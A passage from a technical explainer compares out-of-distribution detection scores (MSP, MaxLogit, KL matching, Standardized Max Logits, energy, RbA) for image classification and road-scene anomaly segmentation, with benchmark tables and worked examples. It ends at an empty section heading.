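MaxLogit has the better means on both networks, with or without the corrections below. On ImageNet the reported gain in AUROC is 2.0 points, but the rows behind the MSP mean of 85.2% average 83.8%, so the gain is closer to 3.5 points. In the main text of the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2022, the MSP means for ImageNet (44.2% and 84.6%) match the rows without Blobs, but the MaxLogit means include Blobs. Leaving Blobs out for both scores gives an AUROC of 84.6% for MSP and 89.0% for MaxLogit.

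The generated pictures lower MaxLogit's average advantage for the ImageNet network and raise it for the Places365 network. For ImageNet, the average AUROC gain is 2.7 points on the three generated sets and 4.3 on the three sets of photographs. For Places365, Blobs alone accounts for 26 of the 50 AUROC points gained across the five rows, and for 53 of the 80 points by which FPR95 falls. The average gain on Textures and Places69 is still a substantial 8.5 AUROC points.

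MSP does better than MaxLogit in a few cases. On Blobs with the ImageNet network, its FPR95 is 26% against 32% for MaxLogit, and its AUROC is slightly higher. On Places69, its FPR95 is slightly lower. Places69 is the set most like open-set recognition, because it shows ordinary scenes from classes the network has not learned. Both detectors do poorly on it and would flag nearly nine in ten familiar scenes to catch 95% of the new ones.

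On CIFAR-10, MSP reached an AUROC of 90.08% and MaxLogit 90.22%, a gain of 0.14 points. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that small-scale tests had hidden how useful the largest logit is. The contrast fits their explanation, but the number of classes isn't the only thing that changed. *MOS* (2021), which also moved OOD testing from CIFAR to ImageNet, points out that ImageNet has much higher-resolution pictures as well as at least ten times as many labels. The OOD test sets also differ.

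The two large networks allow a slightly better comparison because both were tested on Textures. MaxLogit gains 7 AUROC points there with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 14 with Places365's 365. If the gain depended only on the number of classes, it would be larger for ImageNet. Similarity between classes could still explain both results if scene categories overlap more than object categories do, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure this.

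MaxLogit can also be combined with ODIN, the 2017 method that uses a softmax temperature and small changes to the image. On ImageNet, the combination lowered FPR95 from 35.8% to 33.6% and raised AUROC from 87.2% to 88.8%. Dividing every logit by the same temperature cannot change MaxLogit's ranking, so the improvement must come from the changes to the image.

### Thousands of classes

ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. Earlier work had suggested that Vision Transformers pre-trained on it make OOD detection almost trivial. (A Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another.) That work used CIFAR-10 for its unfamiliar pictures, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. They therefore built a new test set, Species, from over 700,000 photographs of more than a thousand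 species absent from ImageNet-21K.

They tested three networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K: a ResNet variant, a ViT, and an MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but has simpler layers. The table gives the AUROC of MSP, then MaxLogit, for three of the ten species groups, followed by the mean over all ten.

| Unfamiliar group | ResNet variant | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
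| Microorganisms | 76.3 / 82.4 | 69.3 / 81.0 | 72.7 / 84.9 |
| Fish | 40.6 / 55.5 | 41.2 / 53.6 | 41.8 / 53.4 |
| Mammals | 45.0 / 50.0 | 47.6 / 47.5 | 48.1 / 46.3 |
| Mean of ten groups | 54.6 / 63.2 | 53.7 / 61.9 | 54.7 / 62.5 |

MaxLogit gains about eight points on average with each network, so the advantage doesn't depend on one architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MaxLogit beats MSP on every group with all three networks, but in their own figures it doesn't beat MSP on mammals with the ViT or the MLP-Mixer.

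With every network, MSP has an AUROC below 50% on six of the ten groups: amphibians, arachnids, fish, insects, mammals and mollusks. It therefore tends to rate these unknown animals as *more* familiar than pictures from the known classes. This could happen if a familiar picture's probability is split among many near-duplicate classes, while an unknown fish resembles only one known class. MaxLogit removes most of this reversal, but its AUROCs on the same six groups are between 46% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

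### A check that uses only the probabilities

To test their explanation, Hendrycks and colleagues designed a second score, KL matching. If a low MSP is normal for some classes, a detector should compare each prediction with what is typical of the predicted class. The score works as follows:

- Run the network on familiar validation images and group them by predicted class. This step needs no labels.
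- Average the softmax probabilities within each group. The result is a template dₖ for class k.
- For a new image with probabilities p, compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each template, KL(p ‖ dₖ) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / dₖⱼ). This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
- Use the smallest of these divergences as the anomaly score.

Suppose a classifier has three classes (husky, malamute and cat), and their templates are (0.55, 0.43, 0.02), (0.40, 0.58, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Huskies and malamutes often share the probability, but cats stand apart. Two new pictures have the same MSP:

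| Picture | Husky | Malamute | Cat | MSP | Smallest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| Y | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1.35 |

X matches the husky template almost exactly, so KL matching treats it as familiar. Y splits its probability between a husky and a cat. No template does this, so KL matching flags Y.

KL matching uses only the softmax probabilities, yet it recovers most of MaxLogit's advantage over MSP. On the three sets of photographs for the ImageNet network, the average AUROC is 78.0% for MSP, 81.0% for KL matching and 82.3% for MaxLogit. On the two sets for Places365, the averages are 63.0%, 72.0% and 71.5%. For these networks, the probabilities must therefore still contain most of the information that MSP leaves out. The weight-sum argument led to the same conclusion for networks trained by plain gradient descent with enough weight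 decay.

KL matching has a higher mean AUROC than MaxLogit on ImageNet, but only because of Blobs. Without them, MaxLogit is ahead, 89.0% to 86.8%. KL matching's lead in AUPR is larger and more consistent. On photographs, the ImageNet network's AUPR averages 44% with KL matching and 30% with MaxLogit, so the inputs KL matching ranks as most anomalous are more often unfamiliar than those MaxLogit ranks highest.

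The two scores performed similarly overall, and Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit because it needs no extra data. Basart, one of those colleagues, reports in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), that a score comparing outputs with typical outputs for each class beat the baseline in every task except segmentation.

The KL matching result supports this explanation but doesn't fully confirm it. It shows that the pattern of the smaller probabilities helps to identify unfamiliar inputs, but not how many of MSP's mistakes come from pictures in closely related classes. Comparing MSP's error rates on classes with and without close neighbours would test that directly.

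### Pictures with several labels

In multi-label classification, one picture can belong to several classes at once. A street photograph might contain a person, a bicycle and a dog. Softmax does not suit this task, because a higher probability for one class lowers the probabilities of the others. Multi-label networks usually apply the sigmoid function to each logit instead:

σ(zₖ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

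This gives each class its own probability of being present, and the probabilities need not add up to one. A logit of zero means a probability of one half, so a positive logit means the class is probably present and a negative one means it is probably absent.

The zero point gives meaning to an offset shared by all the logits. The usual loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and its gradient for a logit is σ(zₖ) − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 if the class is present and 0 if it is absent. Adding 3 to all the logits would raise every probability and change this loss, but would not change a softmax loss. Training with the per-class loss therefore fixes the level of the logits as well as the differences between them.

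Applying softmax to such a network anyway can reverse the ranking of two pictures, as in this made-up example with 20 classes:

| Picture | Logits | Largest sigmoid probability | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with three known objects | 5 for three classes, −7 for the other 17 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Octopus, not a known class | −2 for one class, −7 for the other 19 | 0.12 | 0.89 |

For the street, the logits indicate that three known objects are almost certainly present, but softmax splits the probability among them. For the octopus, the logits indicate that every class is probably absent. Softmax still gives the least unlikely class a probability of 0.89, because it keeps only the differences between the logits.

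Hendrycks and colleagues tested the scores on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 object classes. They started from a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with two new layers, and trained with the Adam optimizer. For unfamiliar pictures they chose 20 ImageNet-21K classes by hand, among them dolphins, octopuses, croissants and bamboo, that occur in neither collection nor in the 1,000 ImageNet classes used for pre-training. The results are in percent:

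| Score | PASCAL VOC (FPR95 / AUROC) | MS-COCO (FPR95 / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 35.6 / 90.9 | 40.4 / 90.3 |
| MSP | 82.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 70.7 |
| Local outlier factor | 84.0 / 68.4 | 78.4 / 70.2 |
| Mean of all logits | 98.2 / 47.9 | 94.5 / 55.5 |

(The local outlier factor is an older method that checks whether an input's feature vector lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.)

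Hendrycks and colleagues point out that applying a softmax to the MS-COCO network lowers AUROC by 19.6 points. On PASCAL VOC, the drop is 16.7 points. Both drops are much larger than the difference on ImageNet, even though these networks have far fewer classes, so MaxLogit can have a big advantage without a large label set.

The loss in this comparison comes from using a softmax that the network was never trained with, so it is weaker evidence against probabilities in general. The network's own probabilities come from a sigmoid, which always rises with its input. The largest sigmoid probability therefore ranks pictures exactly as MaxLogit does and gives the same AUROC of about 90%.

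Used alone, the mean of all logits performs close to chance as a detector on both datasets, even though the zero point has a meaning in these networks. Most classes are absent from any picture, familiar or not, and their logits dominate the mean. It is more useful to check whether at least one logit is high.

### What later comparisons found

Hendrycks and colleagues recommended MaxLogit as the new baseline for large problems, but later results are more mixed. In the LogitGap experiments by Liang and colleagues, MSP performed much better than MaxLogit for CLIP on distant images, and the two scores performed almost equally for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 result is more surprising because the familiar data and the type of network were the same as in the original comparison, although the unfamiliar pictures were different and the training recipes may have been too.

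A lead of a few points can depend on which unfamiliar pictures the researchers choose. In the original ImageNet results, MaxLogit leads by seven points on Textures but by two on LSUN, so a different mix of test sets would give a different average. *ViM* (2022) warns that earlier collections of unfamiliar pictures may bias comparisons because researchers gathered them from a predefined list of tags. A detector could do well on a few narrow kinds of picture and badly on the rest. The paper introduces OpenImage-O, 17,632 manually checked pictures with a more natural spread of subjects.

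*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that unfamiliar pictures from another collection may differ from the familiar ones in style or resolution, so a detector can succeed without recognising that the content is new. The benchmark takes its unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, choosing ones whose content doesn't closely match any of the 1,000 classes. Examples include a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". Ordinary ImageNet tests count such pictures as familiar, so they wrongly penalise a detector for giving them a low score.

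The two kinds of score are not always equivalent, even when there are few classes. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay et al., 2025) treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. It trained a linear classifier on top of three fixed, pre-trained networks and compared MSP with the energy score. With six classes, the energy score can exceed MaxLogit by at most 1.8.

| Pre-trained network | MSP (AUROC) | Energy (AUROC) |
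|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| CLIP | 84.5 | 87.5 |

Energy leads by three to five points with only six known classes, though some of them, such as cats and dogs, look alike. Bhatti and colleagues did not test MaxLogit, so this result is only indirect evidence for it. Their formula for energy also has the opposite sign to their description of it, so the comparison assumes that their code follows the description. Moving from ResNet-50 to CLIP raised MSP's AUROC by 24 points, so the choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score.

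In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested MSP and MaxLogit, among other methods, on three divisions of the ImageNet classes. In one division, all the known classes are dogs and the unknown classes are very different from dogs. The other two differ in how similar the known and unknown classes are. Some networks were also trained on outliers, and the most helpful way to do this was with a loss that teaches the network to give every known class the same probability on an outlier. This loss improved almost every detection method, and OpenMax was among those that made the best use of the better-trained networks. Most methods still did poorly on unknown classes that had not appeared in training, especially in the harder divisions.

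Bisgin and colleagues explain why no choice of score can solve this. If known and unknown pictures produce overlapping feature vectors, a method that only processes the network's output cannot distinguish them. MSP and MaxLogit are both computed from the same logits, so they share this limit.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) argue in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the effect of the class count has received too little attention. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, covers datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, and a 2023 extension added larger datasets and newer models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say neither version examined how the number of training classes affects detection. They also note that in the first version, detection was sometimes easier on ImageNet than on CIFAR, even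 though ImageNet is more complex.

Their own experiments include CIFAR-100 both with its original 100 classes and with those classes merged into broader groups. This comes closer to isolating the effect of similar classes, because the photographs stay the same while the labels become coarser. They compared MSP, MaxLogit and many other scores on a ViT and on convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet. How well detection worked depended largely on the features a network had learned. For strongly unfamiliar inputs, the scores they single out on convolutional networks use the geometry of the feature vectors. On the ViT, they single out one score based on gradients and another based on how well a compressed description can reconstruct the feature vector. They don't single out MSP or MaxLogit for either type of network.

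## Can the largest logit find unknown objects within a scene?

The tests described so far give each image a single score. A driving scene needs finer-grained scores, because everything in it may be familiar except a sofa lying on the road. Semantic segmentation networks assign a class, such as road, sidewalk or car, to every pixel by computing a separate set of logits for each one.

A network with no class for sofas still has to give a sofa's pixels one of its existing labels. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, show that a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, frequently labels unknown objects on the road as "road" with very high confidence. They attribute this to the training data, which contains so many road pixels that the network is biased towards predicting road. This mistake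 is especially dangerous because a car that relied on the label would drive into the object.

Anomaly segmentation adds a novelty score for every pixel, which gives a map of the scene. MSP and MaxLogit work for this unchanged because each pixel has its own logits. If the score works, the sofa appears on the map as a patch of low values.

### The CAOS benchmark

Testing such a map requires pictures that contain unknown objects and labels that mark their exact outlines. Blum (2019) made one of the two test sets in *Fishyscapes* by pasting objects into ordinary street scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues object that pasted objects often have the wrong lighting or orientation, so a detector can pick up those flaws instead of detecting that the object is new. They also criticise Lost and Found, a collection of real road hazards, because it comes from one city and only nine of its objects are absent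 from the training data.

Their alternative is the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, which has two parts:

- **StreetHazards** comes from a driving simulator. The researchers inserted 250 object models, including kangaroos, pirate ships and grandfather clocks, and rendered each scene with the object in it, so that the lighting is consistent. The network learns 12 classes from three simulated towns, and the 1,500 test pictures come from two other towns.
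- **BDD-Anomaly** uses real photographs from the BDD100K driving collection. Motorcycles, bicycles and trains serve as the unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture containing one of them from the training and validation data, which left 6,280 training pictures and 810 test pictures.

Both parts have weaknesses. The simulated objects may have unrealistic sizes or appear in unlikely places. BDD100K contains only 180 trains, compared with 4,296 motorcycles and 10,229 bicycles, so the real photographs mostly test whether a method can detect two-wheelers.

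The table gives the results in percent for a PSPNet (a common segmentation network) built on a ResNet-101. Anomalous pixels are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

| Score | StreetHazards (FPR95 / AUROC / AUPR) | BDD-Anomaly (FPR95 / AUROC / AUPR) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.7 / 87.7 / 6.6 | 24.5 / 87.7 / 3.7 |
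| MaxLogit | 26.5 / 89.3 / 10.6 | 14.0 / 92.6 / 5.4 |
| Dropout | 79.4 / 69.9 / 7.5 | 16.6 / 90.8 / 4.3 |
| Background class | 69.0 / 58.6 / 4.5 | 40.1 / 69.7 / 1.1 |
| Autoencoder | 91.7 / 66.1 / 2.2 | 74.1 / 64.0 / 0.7 |

(Dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. The background score is the probability of a catch-all class. The autoencoder is a separate network that tries to reproduce the picture, and its score is the error at each pixel.)

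MaxLogit is best on every measure. StreetHazards has only 12 known classes, so MaxLogit again leads without a large label set. Error rates are still high. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in StreetHazards, MaxLogit would also flag more than a quarter of the ordinary pixels.

AUPR is low for every method because anomalous pixels are rare. They fill 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image on average, so random scores would have an AUPR of about 0.8%. In a sample of 10,000 pixels, about 83 would be anomalous and 9,917 ordinary. At its FPR95 of 14.0%, MaxLogit would catch 79 of the anomalous pixels and flag 1,388 ordinary ones, so about one flagged pixel in 19 would be anomalous, compared with about one in 32 for MSP.

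Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure separately for every picture and then averaged the results, because all the pixels together would not fit in memory. This hides differences in logit level between pictures. Suppose that in daylight the largest logit is 10 for familiar pixels and 6 for an unknown object, and that at night these values fall to 5 and 2. AUROC is 100% within each picture, but a single threshold high enough to catch the daytime object would also flag the entire night scene. If all four kinds of pixel are equally common, pooling the two pictures gives an AUROC of 75%. A car needs one threshold for many scenes, so the CAOS figures may be optimistic for practical use.

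### False alarms at the edges of things

Both scores produce many false alarms along the boundaries between known classes. Where road meets sidewalk, a network may split a pixel's probability between the two classes, as it does between similar dog breeds. This lowers MSP even though both classes are known.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw fewer of these false alarms with MaxLogit. They suggest that one class may "hand off" to the other, with the second logit rising before the first has dropped. The largest logit would then stay level across the boundary. Made-up logits for a row of pixels show how this would work:

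| Pixel | Road | Sidewalk | Sky | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 4 | −6 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Road, near the edge | 10 | 8 | −6 | 0.88 | 10 |
| Edge | 10 | 10 | −6 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Sidewalk, near the edge | 8 | 10 | −6 | 0.88 | 10 |
| Sidewalk | 4 | 10 | −6 | 1.00 | 10 |
| *Unknown object* | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 6 |

An MSP threshold that flags the unknown object also flags the three pixels around the edge, while a MaxLogit threshold of 8 flags only the object.

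Hendrycks and colleagues offer the hand-off as a potential explanation but do not test it. Plotting the largest logit along lines that cross known boundaries would test it directly. The largest logit may not stay perfectly level there, because Zhang and colleagues write that boundary pixels have lower largest logits than pixels in the middle of a region. If both logits dipped to 5 at the edge, MaxLogit would give the edge a higher anomaly score than the unknown object.

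Zhang and colleagues propose a score for this situation, the largest logit minus the smallest. They reason that a boundary pixel still has a very low logit for some classes. Between road and sidewalk, for example, the network may give those two classes similar logits but give sky a very low one. On an unknown object, they expect comparably low logits for all classes. If the boundary pixel has logits (5, 5, −6) and the object pixel has (6, 3, 0), the differences are 11 and 6, so the boundary pixel now scores as more familiar.

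Adding the same offset to every logit of a pixel changes neither the difference between the largest and smallest logits nor LogitGap. However, the difference depends on a single smallest logit, so an unusually low value for one irrelevant class could make an unknown object look familiar. LogitGap is less exposed to this because it averages all the logits other than the largest.

### Standardized Max Logits

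Even away from boundaries, using one MaxLogit threshold for every class is a problem. The classes' weight vectors can differ in length and their biases can differ too, so the largest logit might typically be 12 where the network predicts road but only 7 where it predicts a pole. A threshold of 8 would then flag most real poles as unknown and miss a sofa that the network labels "road" with a logit of 9.

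Standardized Max Logits (SML), a method from 2021, corrects for this without retraining the network or using outside data. It has three steps.

**Standardize by predicted class.** SML runs the network on the training pictures and groups the pixels by predicted class. For each class c, it records the mean μ_c and the standard deviation σ_c of the largest logit. The score of a new pixel with predicted class c is

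S = (z_max − μ_c) / σ_c

This is the number of standard deviations by which the largest logit is above or below what is normal for that class. Made-up figures show the effect:

| Pixel | Predicted class | MaxLogit | Class mean | Standard deviation | SML score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | Road | 9 | 12 | 1 | −3 |
| Real pole | Pole | 6 | 7 | 2 | −0.5 |

MaxLogit ranks the pole as more anomalous than the sofa, and SML reverses that order. SML subtracts the same mean and divides by the same standard deviation, σ_c, for every pixel with predicted class c, so the ranking within each class stays the same. It can therefore only improve comparisons between pixels with different predicted classes. It also can't remove an offset that varies from pixel to pixel, since raising all of a pixel's logits by 1 still raises its SML score by 1/σ_c.

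**Suppress the boundaries.** SML marks a strip of pixels on either side of each boundary between predicted classes. It replaces the score of a pixel in the strip with the average score of its neighbours outside the strip, then makes the strip narrower and repeats. Suppose seven pixels in a row have these scores, with the middle three in the strip:

0.2, 0.1, −2.5, −2.8, −2.4, 0.0, 0.1

The first pass replaces −2.5 with 0.1 and −2.4 with 0.0, the values of the neighbours just outside the strip. After the strip narrows, the middle pixel has two corrected neighbours and takes their average, 0.05. Standardizing first matters because the neighbours may belong to different classes, and averaging raw logits would mix values with different ranges.

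The previous step leaves pixels far from a boundary unchanged, and some of these have isolated low scores. SML smooths these out by replacing each score with a weighted average over the surrounding area. It samples pixels at intervals so that a few of them cover a wider area. This relies on neighbouring pixels usually belonging to the same thing.

The last two steps could also weaken the signal from a real obstacle. If the network gives a small unknown object a different label from the road around it, much of the object may lie inside the boundary strip and take on scores from the road. Smoothing poses a similar risk for objects only a few pixels wide.

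### Better scores and better training

Zhang and colleagues list results for several scores on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the second Fishyscapes test set, which uses real road hazards filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The table gives average precision (AP), a way of computing AUPR, and FPR95 for two versions of DeepLabv3+, another common segmentation network, both trained on Cityscapes. For the last three rows, they also trained the final layer on outliers.

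| Score | Wide ResNet-38 (AP / FPR95) | ResNet-101 (AP / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.6 / 40.6 | 6.0 / 45.6 |
| MaxLogit | 14.6 / 42.2 | 18.8 / 38.1 |
| Energy | 16.1 / 41.8 | 25.8 / 32.3 |
| SML | 22.7 / 33.5 | 36.6 / 14.5 |
| MaxLogit, outlier training | 71.9 / 6.4 | 67.4 / 9.4 |
| Energy, outlier training | 70.9 / 5.9 | 69.9 / 8.4 |
| Largest minus smallest, outlier training | 70.8 / 5.5 | 66.3 / 5.7 |

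MaxLogit roughly triples MSP's AP on both networks. It beats MSP on every measure in CAOS, but here its FPR95 is slightly worse than MSP's on the Wide ResNet. SML is the best of the four scores that need no extra training, and it beats MaxLogit by 8 AP points on one network and 18 on the other. These figures are for SML as a whole, so they don't show how much each of its steps contributes.

Energy also beats MaxLogit, by 7 AP points on the ResNet-101. Part of the reason may be how it scores pixels at boundaries. When an edge pixel has two plausible classes with logits tied at 10 and the rest are far lower, its energy score is 10.7, slightly higher than its MaxLogit score of 10.

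The outlier training makes a much bigger difference than any change of score. Zhang and colleagues pasted objects from MS-COCO into Cityscapes scenes, after using an image generator to give the objects the look of Cityscapes. They then retrained only the final layer, with an added penalty on the five largest logits λ of each pasted pixel:

−log σ(−2λ)

The penalty is 6.0 for a logit of 3 and 0.002 for a logit of −3, so training pushes down the largest logits on objects that belong to no class. Like the per-class loss for images with several labels, this penalty makes the level of the logits meaningful, so MaxLogit can use it.

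Outlier training also raises MSP's AP on the ResNet-101 to about 51%, well above SML without outlier training, but MSP remains 16 points behind MaxLogit on the same retrained network. Matching the style of the pasted objects to the street scenes accounts for 16 points of MaxLogit's gain in AP. Without style matching, a network can learn to detect pasted objects by their different look, which doesn't help it find a real sofa.

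The difference between the largest and smallest logits gives the lowest FPR95 on both networks, as Zhang and colleagues intended, but a slightly lower AP. They report this score only after outlier training, so its performance on an ordinary network is unknown.

### Current benchmarks

Much recent work also uses SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), a benchmark of real images with a public leaderboard. According to *SAFe* (2026), the benchmark's AnomalyTrack targets larger anomalies anywhere in the scene, while its ObstacleTrack focuses on small obstacles on the road. Models are still usually trained on Cityscapes.

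*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) surveys results on ObstacleTrack, whose 327 test images include night and snow scenes. Scores based on a network's uncertainty generally ranked near the bottom. MSP had an AP of 15.7%, while the top method, RbA, had 95.1%. The survey's figures are computed over the pooled pixels of all images, unlike those from the CAOS tests.

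Shoeb and colleagues also tested MaxLogit on a newer network built on DINOv2, an image model that learned its features without labels:

| Method | ObstacleTrack (AP / FPR95) | LostAndFound-NoKnown (AP / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 42.7 / 4.3 | 60.2 / 12.9 |
| Softmax entropy | 42.7 / 4.3 | 36.9 / 14.9 |
| Maximized entropy, outlier training | 81.5 / 1.0 | 85.4 / 1.2 |

(LostAndFound-NoKnown is a filtered version of Lost and Found. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes.)

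They conclude that MaxLogit significantly outperforms MSP, but the experiment includes no MSP result for this network. The nearest substitute is softmax entropy, which ties with MaxLogit on ObstacleTrack and trails it by 23 AP points on the other set. The comparison with outlier training is more reliable because all three rows use the same network design. Training on outliers nearly doubled AP on ObstacleTrack but lowered the network's accuracy on known classes by about two points.

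#### Segmenters that predict masks

Most of the leading methods on ObstacleTrack use Mask2Former, a segmentation network that works with whole regions. It predicts a set of masks, each of which has a value mᵢ between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a probability pᵢ(k) for each class k. The score of class k at a pixel is

qₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

These scores do not have to add up to one. If no mask for a known class covers a pixel, all of its scores can be low, which a softmax over the classes would not allow. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this directly. Its anomaly score is −Σₖ tanh(qₖ), where tanh is a function that flattens out at 1 for large inputs. Three made-up pixels show how it behaves:

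| Pixel | Road score | Sidewalk score | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.95 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.92 |
| Unknown object | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 |

The unknown object has the highest anomaly score. The edge pixel looks entirely familiar because RbA adds up the support for all known classes, regardless of how that support is split among them. Taking only the largest class score would give the edge pixel 0.5 and make it look doubtful.

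Outlier training explains only part of RbA's lead. Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 87.9% on ObstacleTrack for RbA without this training, about twice what MaxLogit achieved on the DINOv2 network. The networks differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of masks alone.

More recent results come from Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, who trained a mask-based network on street scenes with familiar objects moved to places where they don't belong, such as a trash bin in the driving lane. The table compares it with SML and four other methods, again as AP / FPR95:

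| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SML | 36.6 / 14.5 | – | – |
| RbA | 70.8 / 6.3 | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 46.0 / 4.4 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
| UNO | 74.8 / 2.7 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| PixOOD | 93.6 / 0.5 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| LARAD | 77.8 / 11.6 | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.1 |

All of these methods except SML and PixOOD predict masks. PixOOD compares DINOv2 features with features typical of each known class and uses no outlier training. It is far ahead on Lost & Found but weak on AnomalyTrack, so predicting masks does not work best for every kind of object. On Lost & Found, LARAD's FPR95 is only about three points lower than SML's. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker results there to very small, isolated obstacles, which a method that relies on scene layout tends to miss.

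Other 2026 comparisons also put the simple scores well behind other methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores below 12 on ObstacleTrack images for both MSP and SML, against 69.8 for Mask2Anomaly. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and the best possible score is 100. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a method that needs no retraining beats MSP, MaxLogit and SML, but methods with outlier training have the strongest results overall, especially on Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are themselves pasted in.

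The stronger methods take more compute to run or train. Shoeb and colleagues note that RbA and UNO use a network with about 200 million parameters, which makes them impractical for real-time use in a car. Mask-based scores also don't transfer easily to other kinds of network, whereas MaxLogit works on any segmenter that produces logits.

Confidence scores that take little compute can still be useful when combined with other information. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) pairs confidence with estimated depth, and only on the road surface. It reports strong results for obstacles on the road and weaker ones on a dataset where anomalies also appear on sidewalks, in vegetation and in the sky. LARAD starts with a map of one minus the largest class score at each pixel, and uses it to choose which parts of the scene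 its anomaly detector examines.

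## Why do familiar inputs produce longer feature vectors?

The largest logit tends to be lower on unfamiliar content, whether a network scores a whole photograph or one pixel of a street scene. The cross-entropy loss does not reward a high general level of the logits, so the difference must have another cause. The main candidate is the feature norm, the length of the feature vector h. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the logit of class k is

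zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖h‖ · cos αₖ + bₖ

where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖h‖ is the feature norm, and αₖ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Van den Bergh and colleagues use the same formula without the bias. For the cat photograph with h = (2, 1), it gives:

| Class | Weight norm | Feature norm | Cosine | Bias | Logit |
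|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.80 | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog | 1.12 | 2.24 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse | 0.50 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

Weights and biases stay fixed after training, so a class's logit varies between pictures only with the length of the feature vector and its angle to the class's weight vector. The teapot's feature vector, (0.4, 0.2), points in the same direction as the cat's but is one fifth as long, so its cat logit is 0.8 instead of 4.

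Softmax preserves some of the magnitude information in the features, so Vaze and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that softmax cancels it. Without biases, a longer feature vector spreads the logits further apart, which raises both MSP and MaxLogit. The two scores can still disagree when a long vector lies between two classes, because the top two logits are nearly equal, which keeps MSP low.

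### What the loss rewards

Suppose the cat photograph's feature vector changes in length but not direction. The table gives the cross-entropy loss for each length, first with the correct label and then with the label "dog", which makes the network's answer wrong.

| Feature vector | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| (2, 1) | 0.17 | 2.17 |
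| (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| (0, 0) | 1.29 | 1.29 |

A longer feature vector lowers the loss when the network classifies an input correctly. When the network is wrong, a longer vector makes it more confident in the wrong answer, so a shorter one keeps the loss lower.

The same holds more generally. Write aₖ = ‖wₖ‖ cos αₖ for the amount that each unit of length adds to the logit of class k. If c is the correct class, lengthening the vector changes the loss at the rate

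Σₖ pₖ aₖ − a_c

The sum is an average of the aₖ weighted by the probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest aₖ. If the correct class has the largest aₖ, the rate is negative and more length always lowers the loss. The benefit shrinks as the network becomes confident, but it never reaches zero. For the cat photograph, the loss falls at a rate of 0.17 per unit of length when h = (2, 1) and 0.02 when h = (4, 2). If a wrong class has the largest aₖ, the average eventually rises above a_c as the vector grows, and further length increases the loss.

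When the network gets an answer wrong, it can reduce the loss by shortening the feature vector or by turning it towards the correct class, which lowers the loss further if it succeeds. Length matters most for pictures that the network can't classify reliably. Vaze and colleagues mention that earlier research noticed that networks tend to map hard examples closer to the origin, where feature vectors are short.

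### How long must the vector be?

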